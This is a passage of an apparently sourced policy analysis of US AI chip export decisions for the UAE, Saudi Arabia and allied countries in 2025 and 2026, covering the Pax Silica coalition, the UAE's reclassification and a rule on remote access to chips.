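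In May, Saudi Arabia had made no public commitment on chip diversion. By the time of the approvals, it had given the US government formal assurances. Alper and Nellis later reported for Reuters that these had been a condition of buying advanced chips. Neither government published the wording of the assurances.

The crown prince also raised the Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. It is impossible to say what the kingdom gave in return for AI access in particular, because the White House did not tie any part of the increase to chips and the same visit produced agreements on nuclear energy, critical minerals and arms, including future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets.

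### Far fewer chips than the headlines

The approvals were small compared with the numbers reported in May. The H100-equivalent figures below assume that every chip in a quota or order was a GB300.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported UAE quota, each year | 500,000 | 1.9 million |
| G42's reported share, each year | 100,000 | 380,000 |
| G42's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 |
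| Humain's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 |
| Humain's first Nvidia order, May 2025 | 18,000 | 70,000 |
| Microsoft's UAE licences, September 2025 | About 5,000 | 19,000 |
| Diffusion rule's country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 13,000 | 50,000 |

G42 had permission to buy about a third of the chips it was reportedly due in one year. Humain could buy nearly twice its first order, but it planned for several hundred thousand chips. The number licensed for American companies in the UAE is harder to estimate. At $40,000 a chip, a billion dollars would buy 25,000, so "several billion dollars' worth" was probably well below the 400,000 chips a year that these companies were reportedly going to receive.

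These numbers also make the gap between Biden's and Trump's policies look smaller. The diffusion rule would have let an approved national operator hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026. G42's first approval was for 133,000, which falls between those limits. If the United States had stopped there, G42 would have received roughly what Biden's officials were prepared to allow a company with strong security, rather than the equivalent of 20 to 30 country caps implied by the May reports. But the Commerce Department presented the approvals as a beginning and said it would continue to support such exports.

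The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips, although the UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion and Saudi Arabia almost $1 trillion. Officials evidently did not set these two approvals in proportion to the headline pledges. For the UAE, investment seems to have affected when licences arrived more than how many chips G42 could buy.

### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

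Emirati investors had also put money into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business founded in 2024 and run by Trump's family. Its listed co-founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed at the start of February 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company. They signed the contract on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, also chairs G42.

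A World Liberty spokesman told Weiss (2026), for *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, that the sale had taken place. Weiss notes that the two men who signed for the buyers held top positions at G42, and that another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, listed himself as an adviser to World Liberty. Jaramillo, in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*, relays the *Journal*'s reporting that Eric Trump signed the contract, that $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities, and that two senior officers of companies backed by Tahnoon joined World Liberty's board.

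MGX, the Emirati investment fund, invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with USD1, a World Liberty stablecoin designed to be worth one dollar. The $2 billion went to Binance, not to the Trump family. But a stablecoin's issuer normally invests the dollars that back it and keeps the interest, so World Liberty could earn money for as long as Binance held the coins. At 4% interest, $2 billion would yield $80 million a year.

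| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Emirati-backed investors sign the contract for 49% of World Liberty |
| March 2025 | Tahnoon brings the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge to the White House; World Liberty launches USD1 |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 to invest in Binance |
| 15 May 2025 | Trump and the UAE's president unveil the Abu Dhabi campus |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department announces G42's approval |
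| February 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal* reveals the 49% stake |

In August 2026 the *Journal* reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% of a holding company World Liberty had created to obtain a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A US banking regulator had preliminarily approved the planned bank a few weeks earlier.

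World Liberty and the White House deny any link to the chips. David Wachsman, the company's spokesman, called the idea "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had any role in the sale. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were no conflicts of interest. David Warrington, the White House counsel, said Trump had "no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". He also said Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

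Some of these answers don't address the main concern. A trust run by Trump's children keeps him from managing the business, but not necessarily from profiting from it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) reports that the financial disclosure forms Trump filed in 2025 listed $57.3 million from World Liberty token sales. It also quotes a person close to Witkoff who said Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but not involved in them.

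Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the sale "corruption, plain and simple" and wanted officials to testify about whether they had profited. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes her making the same connection in July, when the United States gave G42 licence-free access.

World Liberty has confirmed the sale and the chip approvals are public, so it is established that a foreign official who chaired G42 had a large financial interest in the president's family company while the president's administration decided how many chips G42 could buy. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whether or not it affected the decisions. The account of how the proceeds were divided relies on the *Journal*'s sources and company documents.

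Any claim that the money changed a chip decision is an inference from timing and motive. Neither Weiss nor Jaramillo cites a document or witness showing that it did. The fivefold rise in the UAE's planned quota fits the suspicion, especially since some officials thought the United States got too little for it. But the administration had argued publicly that large exports would keep customers from buying from Huawei and bring investment to the United States. Humain also received as many chips as G42, though the reports on World Liberty name no Saudi investor.

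### The March 2026 draft rule

In May 2025, BIS had promised a replacement for the diffusion rule. On 26 February 2026, a government website listed a planned rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review. A week later, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rule would require American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators, wherever the buyer was.

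Alper and Nellis saw a document setting out conditions that grew with the number of chips. The power figures below are estimates that assume 2 kilowatts per chip, as Lennart Heim's calculation for Abu Dhabi did.

| Number of chips | Approximate power | Conditions under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Under 2 megawatts | A possible licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to prevent clustering |
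| Up to 100,000 | Up to 200 megawatts | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Up to 400 megawatts | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | 400 megawatts or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

To use the small-purchase exemption, the buyer had to accept software that would stop the chips from being linked to others in a cluster. A hospital running finished models on a few servers might not mind, but a university that wanted to join its chips to a national research cluster would have needed a licence.

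Accounts of the higher levels differ. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis based on press reports, places government assurances only at the top level, where buyers would also have needed to make matching investments. Alper and Nellis place assurances much lower and describe investment and security guarantees as alternatives. On their account, an ally might have been able to offer security guarantees instead of investing.

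It is also unclear how officials would have counted the chips. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, reports that approval would have depended on how much computing power "each end user" wanted. On that basis, South Korea's plan for 260,000 chips would have counted as several orders of about 50,000 to 60,000, all requiring government assurances but none reaching the investment threshold. If officials had added the orders together by country, South Korea would have crossed that threshold.

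### A gigawatt site in an allied country

At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt data centre would hold about 500,000 chips, two and a half times the highest threshold. Under the draft, a Polish company planning one would have needed a US licence, and its government would have had to give Washington assurances about the chips. US export control officials might have inspected the site. The draft would also have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees, or perhaps both.

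The draft's reported terms include no figure for the required investment, but two formulas from the UAE agreement give an idea of the possible cost. Matching the chips dollar for dollar would require $20 billion, at $40,000 a chip. Building an equally powerful data centre in the United States would cost about $38 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. Poland's economy produces roughly $1 trillion a year, so the investment would have equalled between 2% and 4% of its annual output, in addition to the cost of the site at home. For the 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, the same formulas give $28 billion and $53 billion.

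The investment condition may have applied even when the operator was American. The UAE had to make investment plans before Oracle could bring in its chips. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its "historic Middle East agreements".

The effect on allies would have depended on their place in the diffusion rule:

- **Former top-tier countries** would have lost an exemption. The diffusion rule set no limit for companies based in France, Japan or South Korea, while the draft would have required licences for their large purchases.
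- **Former middle-tier countries** would have exchanged a limit for a negotiation. Under the diffusion rule, one approved Polish operator could have held about 84,000 GB300s in 2027, far too few for a gigawatt site. Under the draft, it could have asked for 500,000, if Poland or its investors could meet the conditions.

The draft rule would have given Poland the same formal treatment as Germany by requiring Germany to get permission too. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the earlier diffusion rule had never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. The excluded allies saw faults in that rule, but a company could meet its requirements by protecting the chips.

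The draft would also have given practical meaning to the American promise to "endeavour to facilitate" chip exports to the EU, because European companies would have needed licences.

US policy toward China made the comparison more awkward. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Chinese buyers have Nvidia's second-most advanced chips, subject to security conditions that were still holding up shipments in March. In January BIS began reviewing applications for chips such as the H200 case by case. If the draft had become law, a German order for GB300s and a Chinese order for H200s would both have needed a BIS licence, though China would still have been barred from buying the more advanced GB300.

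### Reactions and withdrawal

Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, thought the rule could help prevent diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he told Alper and Nellis that its worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration meant to use it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The small-purchase restrictions and site visits had a security purpose, but investment in an Ohio data centre would not stop someone in Warsaw from renting chips to a Chinese company.

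An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0" in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Shares in Nvidia and AMD fell about 2% on the day of the first reports. The data-centre trade publication Capacity warned in *Washington* (2026) that the rules could stall projects and threaten countries' digital sovereignty.

The Fudan analysis took the sovereignty argument further, predicting that European and Southeast Asian data centres would become something like American "enclaves" because US officials could inspect servers and demand information about customers. Its example was Nscale, a British company that planned to provide Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s, exactly the top threshold. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in presenting American technology as a trap for its buyers, but some European companies also worried about disclosing customers' secrets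 to a foreign government.

Allied governments appear to have said little in public. They had only eight days between the first reports and the withdrawal, and the White House disowned the draft almost immediately. An official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's views or his administration's policy of encouraging exports. Another called it a "very, very early set of ideas".

That description is hard to accept. According to Axios, the draft was 129 pages long and the sixth version BIS had produced. It had left the Commerce Department for review by other agencies, a step that requires Lutnick's signature. The department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but insisted that it would not return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* that people who knew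 the draft thought it also looked quite burdensome.

The department withdrew the rule on 13 March without giving a reason. A US official said it "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026). A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration over how to spread American AI while protecting national security. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries and would probably want some control over how much each received. So he could have objected to a general rule without objecting to the bargain in it.

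Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete AI export packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications. It would accept proposals for 90 days from 1 April. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said that American leadership depended on the ability "to export our AI to allies around the world". At that point, those allies could still buy the chips without a licence.

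## Pax Silica: a coalition of allies and Gulf states, from December 2025

While the Commerce Department was deciding who could buy AI chips, the State Department was bringing together countries that supply what chips and data centres need. It launched the group, Pax Silica, at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin for "peace" with silica, the raw material of silicon. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. The UAE took part in the summit without signing, and joined a month later.

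### What the members agreed

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers the whole AI supply chain, from refining minerals and generating power to making chips and building frontier models. The signatories planned to work together on infrastructure, incentives and investment security, which includes screening foreign buyers of sensitive companies. They also wanted to coordinate against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and overcapacity. Both are common Western complaints about China, which the declaration does not name.

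The text is worded cautiously on export controls. It mentions cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own rules. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) goes further, describing the group as an initiative to coordinate export controls.

The passage that comes closest to addressing chips is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It gives no quantities, does not define a trusted partner and exempts nobody from licensing. Three months later the Commerce Department was still considering a rule that would have required Japan and South Korea, both founding members, to get licences for large orders.

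The declaration is also not binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, emphasized in its statement on the summit. The European Commission later called it a political statement without legal force, according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relays reporting by Euronews.

### Who joined, and when

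| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar |
| Mid-January 2026 | UAE |
| February 2026, as planned | India |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden |
| By early May 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway |
| 23 June 2026 | European Commission, for the EU |
| By late June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

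Two Gulf monarchies joined before any member of the EU. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reported Qatar's signature, and the State Department soon welcomed the UAE as the ninth signatory. In January Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said talks on Saudi Arabia's membership were in the "early stages", according to EnterpriseAM. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined by December 2026, despite pledging to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States.

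The Netherlands attended the first summit but took six months to sign. In the meantime, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argued in *Pax Silica* that Washington preferred to deal with important European countries one by one, and expected it to start with the Dutch because of ASML's dominance in lithography. More than three months before the EU as a whole joined, Sweden's foreign minister signed during a visit to Houston, according to GovCon Exec's *Sweden Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Strengthen Technology Cooperation*.

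Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for communications and technology, signed for the EU at the State Department, according to Bankier.pl's *Odpowiedź na chińską dominację* (2026). The German and Dutch governments joined separately the same week. Accounts differ on when Greece joined. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) places it in the June group, but Euronews had already counted it as a member at the start of that month.

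Poland does not appear to have signed in its own name, although the Commission's signature covers the EU, of which it is a member. In April 2026 Poland and the United States separately signed a framework on critical minerals and agreed to reduce their dependence on high-risk technology vendors. The Polish government's *Joint Statement on the Strategic Dialogue* (2026), which records these agreements, does not mention Pax Silica. Estonia, which had protested alongside Poland against the diffusion rule, became an observer in June.

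ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August. The table names 23 of them, counting the EU as one. Besides the United States and the EU, these include 11 countries usually counted as US treaty allies. Four more, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, belong to the Rio Treaty, which the usual count leaves out. The other six have no defence treaty with the United States: India, Israel, Singapore, the two Gulf states, and Kazakhstan, which has one with Russia.

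### What qualified a country for membership

The declaration sets no criteria for membership. US officials explained membership by what each country could supply. Helberg called the group a "coalition of capabilities" and contrasted it with traditional alliances, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Tech Capital's *Qatar, UAE to join Pax Silica* lists the capabilities attributed to the founders: advanced manufacturing in Japan, semiconductors in South Korea, logistics in Singapore, minerals in Australia, cybersecurity and chip design in Israel, and AI research in Britain.

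The Gulf states' obvious contributions were energy and money. The State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund in March 2026, hoping to attract sovereign wealth funds as well as private investors. The department's statement on the UAE's accession, reproduced in UAE Preferred's *UAE joins Pax Silica, reinforcing US technology partnership*, described a partnership of nations that "want to remain competitive and prosperous".

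| Initiative | Who could take part | Shared commitment | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council, 2021 | United States and EU | "Shared democratic values" | Outside its scope |
| Export controls and human rights code, 2023 | Participants in the Summit for Democracy | Human rights in export decisions | UAE and Saudi Arabia absent |
| Amodei's proposed entente, 2024 | Democracies, then countries supporting their strategy | The spread of democracy | Possible in the outer circle |
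| Pax Silica, 2025 | No published test; US invitation in practice | Trust, shared interests, prosperity | UAE and Qatar are members |

The declaration does not mention democracy or human rights. Its closest language is "trustworthy systems" and partners "committed to fair market practices", both of which an autocracy can offer. Japan, South Korea and Australia had all subscribed to the human rights code less than three years earlier.

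The contrast comes partly from subject matter. The 2023 code dealt with technology that governments use against their own citizens, so it was bound to address human rights, while Pax Silica deals mainly with shortages and dependence on China. But Pax Silica also covers data centres and frontier models, which a government can use for surveillance. The US-EU council had also discussed both chip supply and AI, and its members still tied their work to democratic values.

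Members could use such language themselves. Five months after the UAE and Qatar joined, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said his country would shape supply chains "together with other democratic countries", according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

The United States asked partners to endorse one political position, on AI regulation. At the June 2026 summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that those three Gulf states were among the signatories. It treats all 35 countries as members of Pax Silica, but a country could sign the statement without joining the group.

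### The American AI Exports Program

A second scheme, the American AI Exports Program, deals with sales. Trump created it by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan. To carry out the order, the Commerce Department called for export packages in March 2026.

Each package must include chips, data storage, models, cloud services, networking, data preparation systems, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The consortium names the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explains who would build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the government help it wants. The Commerce Department consults other departments and selects "priority" packages, which can receive federal support such as loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance.

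The order does not list eligible buyers or mention their form of government. The programme's stated aims are to strengthen relations with allies and to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In practice, a consortium can propose a sale to any country that US export controls allow it to supply. Saudi Arabia could be a customer without belonging to Pax Silica, provided BIS licensed the chips.

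The programme therefore gives allies little that other customers cannot get. A Polish hospital group and a Saudi ministry could both buy a package, and American companies would decide which to approach first. Federal loans could help a poorer ally that cannot match Gulf spending, but they could equally help a company sell to the Gulf.

### From declarations to projects

Helberg called the founding text "an operational document", not just a diplomatic communiqué. After a year, the group had produced more plans than completed projects.

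On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out how they will protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The State Department said the text gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). The declaration proposes five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

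Its scope is broad. Sensitive technology includes materials, components and know-how as well as software, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. But *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, points out that the signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or on binding limits on exports to China. It also relays a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign that week.

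China's foreign ministry responded by warning against ideological dividing lines and exclusive circles in AI. The complaint about exclusivity fits Pax Silica better than the one about ideology, since its members share no ideology beyond an interest in relying less on China.

Funding has come more slowly. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund, for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, but it still had to work with Congress on the funding. In August it offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would use AI to identify risky shipments and speed up the rest. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that the department had spent any of the $250 million or chosen anyone to build the Panama system. The outlet is little known, and a search of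 public records can miss an award, but it is sensible to be cautious about announced sums.

The plan for the Philippines is an industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people protested against it, according to *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) in Focal News, a small local outlet.

### Did allies choose this coalition?

The signatures can support the view that allies accepted a coalition of interests. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom signed the first declaration at the summit with Emirati officials present. Eleven months later the same four signed the second beside the UAE and Qatar. None of them appears to have objected to Gulf membership or asked for a reference to democracy. The European Commission was also positive, writing in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) of "trusted allies and partners"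 and of new opportunities for European business.

A sceptic would reply that the allies had no alternative. They depend on Nvidia's chips, and Trump had threatened in 2025 to restrict exports to countries whose technology laws he disliked. The Commission signed in the same month that the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's strongest models. Elcano, writing before the EU joined, described the group as an umbrella operating under American rules, and thought the lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakened Europe's bargaining position. A government in that position might sign a non-binding text just to stay on good terms with Washington.

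Dependence explains why refusing might have seemed risky, but allies had some choice. Sweden and Finland joined while most of the EU was still outside. Poland apparently never signed separately, and there is no sign that the United States withheld chips from it as a result. Signing required little of these governments, so it is weak evidence of enthusiasm, though it does show that they found it acceptable to work with Gulf monarchies on supply chains. The founding declaration does not make investment a condition for getting chips, so signing it does not show that they accepted such a condition.

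The reservations members expressed were about American power. France was the most outspoken critic in the EU, describing the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* noted the awkward timing, since Brussels was promoting a plan to depend less on foreign technology, including from America. France was not similarly wary of the Gulf, and that same month Macron was celebrating the expansion of the Emirati-backed data-centre project near Paris. In November some EU governments worried that the San Francisco Declaration was too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

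Southeast Asian governments had a more practical interest in the terms. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* suggested that members of ASEAN, the region's main bloc, could negotiate together for local mineral-processing plants, instead of only exporting raw ore. It also proposed that they ask Washington for notice before it restricts their access to frontier models, a guarantee that existing Pax Silica members do not have.

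## June to December 2026: the UAE grouped with allies, Thailand put under licence

In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security. The order made no exception for allies, so researchers in Tokyo and Warsaw lost access along with those in Abu Dhabi. It went further than the diffusion rule, which had limited exports of chips and unpublished model weights but left foreigners free to use American models over the internet. Foreign users had their access back by August.

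The US government treated countries differently on chips, but not according to its alliances. In July BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which is mainly NATO members and other close partners. In November it began requiring licences for AI chips going to Thailand, a treaty ally, and to four other countries.

### Why BIS promoted the UAE

BIS put the July rule into effect on the 10th without inviting public comment. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the UAE out of group D:4 and group D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5.

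BIS gave military reasons first. It said the UAE had worked with the United States for decades against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports, and had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury". Operation Epic Fury was the American name for the campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. BIS did not describe what the UAE had done in the operation.

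It then cited business ties. The UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and, according to BIS, a source of foreign direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". That figure is hard to believe, because the White House had put Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023 and nobody has reported a thirtyfold increase since. BIS may have counted the shares and bonds that Emirati funds hold, or the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. If it counted the pledge, it rewarded the UAE for money the country had mostly not yet invested.

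BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls, calling the country a regional leader, and noted that the bureau keeps an export control officer there. But it acknowledged that "illicit procurement networks" might try to exploit the UAE's ports and new status.

This part of the case is weaker for the UAE than it would have been for any other member of A:5. Four multilateral regimes coordinate export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. The UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of them. India, also an unusual addition, joined A:5 in 2018 after entering three of the four.

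Israel, which fought the war alongside the United States, stayed in the less privileged group A:6. Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4.

### Who in the UAE can buy without a licence

A move from D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips altogether. BIS therefore wrote an exception for the UAE, which the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) as an "entity-specific approval framework". Chips going to the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every user are on an approved list:

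- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the government's contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Anthropic is not among the American companies. A company not on the list can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. They are to consider US security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has complied with export rules. The criteria omit the human rights test that the diffusion rule had set for local operators.

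The UAE government and the eight American companies also gained a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, while G42 and Core42 got only the chips. The exception covers certain military goods, satellites and dual-use equipment, and American companies can use it to bring in thermal cameras and other security equipment for their data centres. The eligible goods include some that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons, the category it has long used to keep police equipment from abusive governments.

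Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, objected in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that press reports had exaggerated the change. It said the rule widened the UAE's access to licence exceptions without abolishing the licence requirements, and that BIS had to approve recipients by name. This is right about military goods and satellites. For AI chips, the distinction matters little to G42, which can now receive them "license-free", in the rule's words.

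The rule also sets no limit on quantity. Less than eight months earlier, G42 had needed permission to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. From July until its approval expired, it could buy any number of chips.

That weakened the link between chips and investment. In 2025 the Commerce Department could withhold licences until the UAE made concrete investment plans, but it cannot do so where no licence is required. BIS wrote that the new access was consistent with the May 2025 agreement and would not compromise the building of American data centres, but it did not make approval conditional on a matching project.

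The deadline of 6 April 2027 gives the United States some of that leverage back. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. BIS did not explain how an Abu Dhabi company could qualify. Moving its headquarters to Texas might formally be enough, even if the same people still controlled it. Under a note to the list, the approval will expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the two companies may need a decision from BIS even if they do move.

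BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Emirati fund that is a partner in the French campus. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected particularly to G42's favourable treatment, because investors backed by its chairman owned 49% of World Liberty Financial.

### The Gulf data centres after the war

The war helped the UAE's legal position but also put its data centres in danger. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. In early March Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted its cloud services in both countries. None of these sites was part of the new AI campus.

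Work on the campus continued, and the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due in December 2026, within the year the partners had promised. That is enough power for about 100,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, but only 4% of the 5 gigawatts planned for the campus. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's first systems with AMD were running.

The war does not seem to have delayed the first phase in Abu Dhabi by much, and it made chips easier for the UAE to import. But it exposed the risk that an enemy of a Gulf government could put the data centres on its territory out of action, since a 10-square-mile campus cannot be hidden or moved. That risk had received less attention in 2025 than diversion or offshoring. Critics had also worried that the Gulf government itself might use the data centres as leverage over the United States.

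This is a stronger argument for spreading chips among several countries than for sending them to allies, because Poland borders Russia and Belarus, and Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

### Megaspeed and the change at Nvidia

The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that supplies AI computing from data centres across Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in breach of US export rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 300,000 chips, more than Nvidia planned to supply to South Korea, though some of the money would have gone on other equipment. The reports do not show how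 many chips reached China.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after a reported affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese government agent, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), published on 25 November, quotes Trump as saying that the United States had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed any risk to national security. By then the US government had blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, which now need a special licence to do business in the United States.

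No court has tested these suspicions. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it was a "legitimate and lawful business", that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that outside lawyers were investigating (*Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). Singapore's authorities had been looking into the company since February 2025, partly over possible false declarations about server purchases. They questioned Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded that there was not enough evidence of a crime.

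The scandal probably explains the timing of the November rule better than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a long-expected measure that could help the department answer its critics. BIS had already drafted licence requirements for Thailand and Malaysia in 2025.

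Unusually, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The day before BIS filed the rule, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked on television whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export restrictions.

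### How the rule on remote access works

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could often rent one legally. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement BIS repeated in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the requirement applied to the company that received the chips, so if a Malaysian company owned them, its Chinese customers could use them from Shenzhen.

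The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of one. (BIS refers throughout to "super intelligence", because Trump has ordered the government to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

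"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the diffusion rule used for its caps. This threshold equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Based on Belfield's estimate, 760 H100s would take roughly two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, so the threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model in reasonable time.

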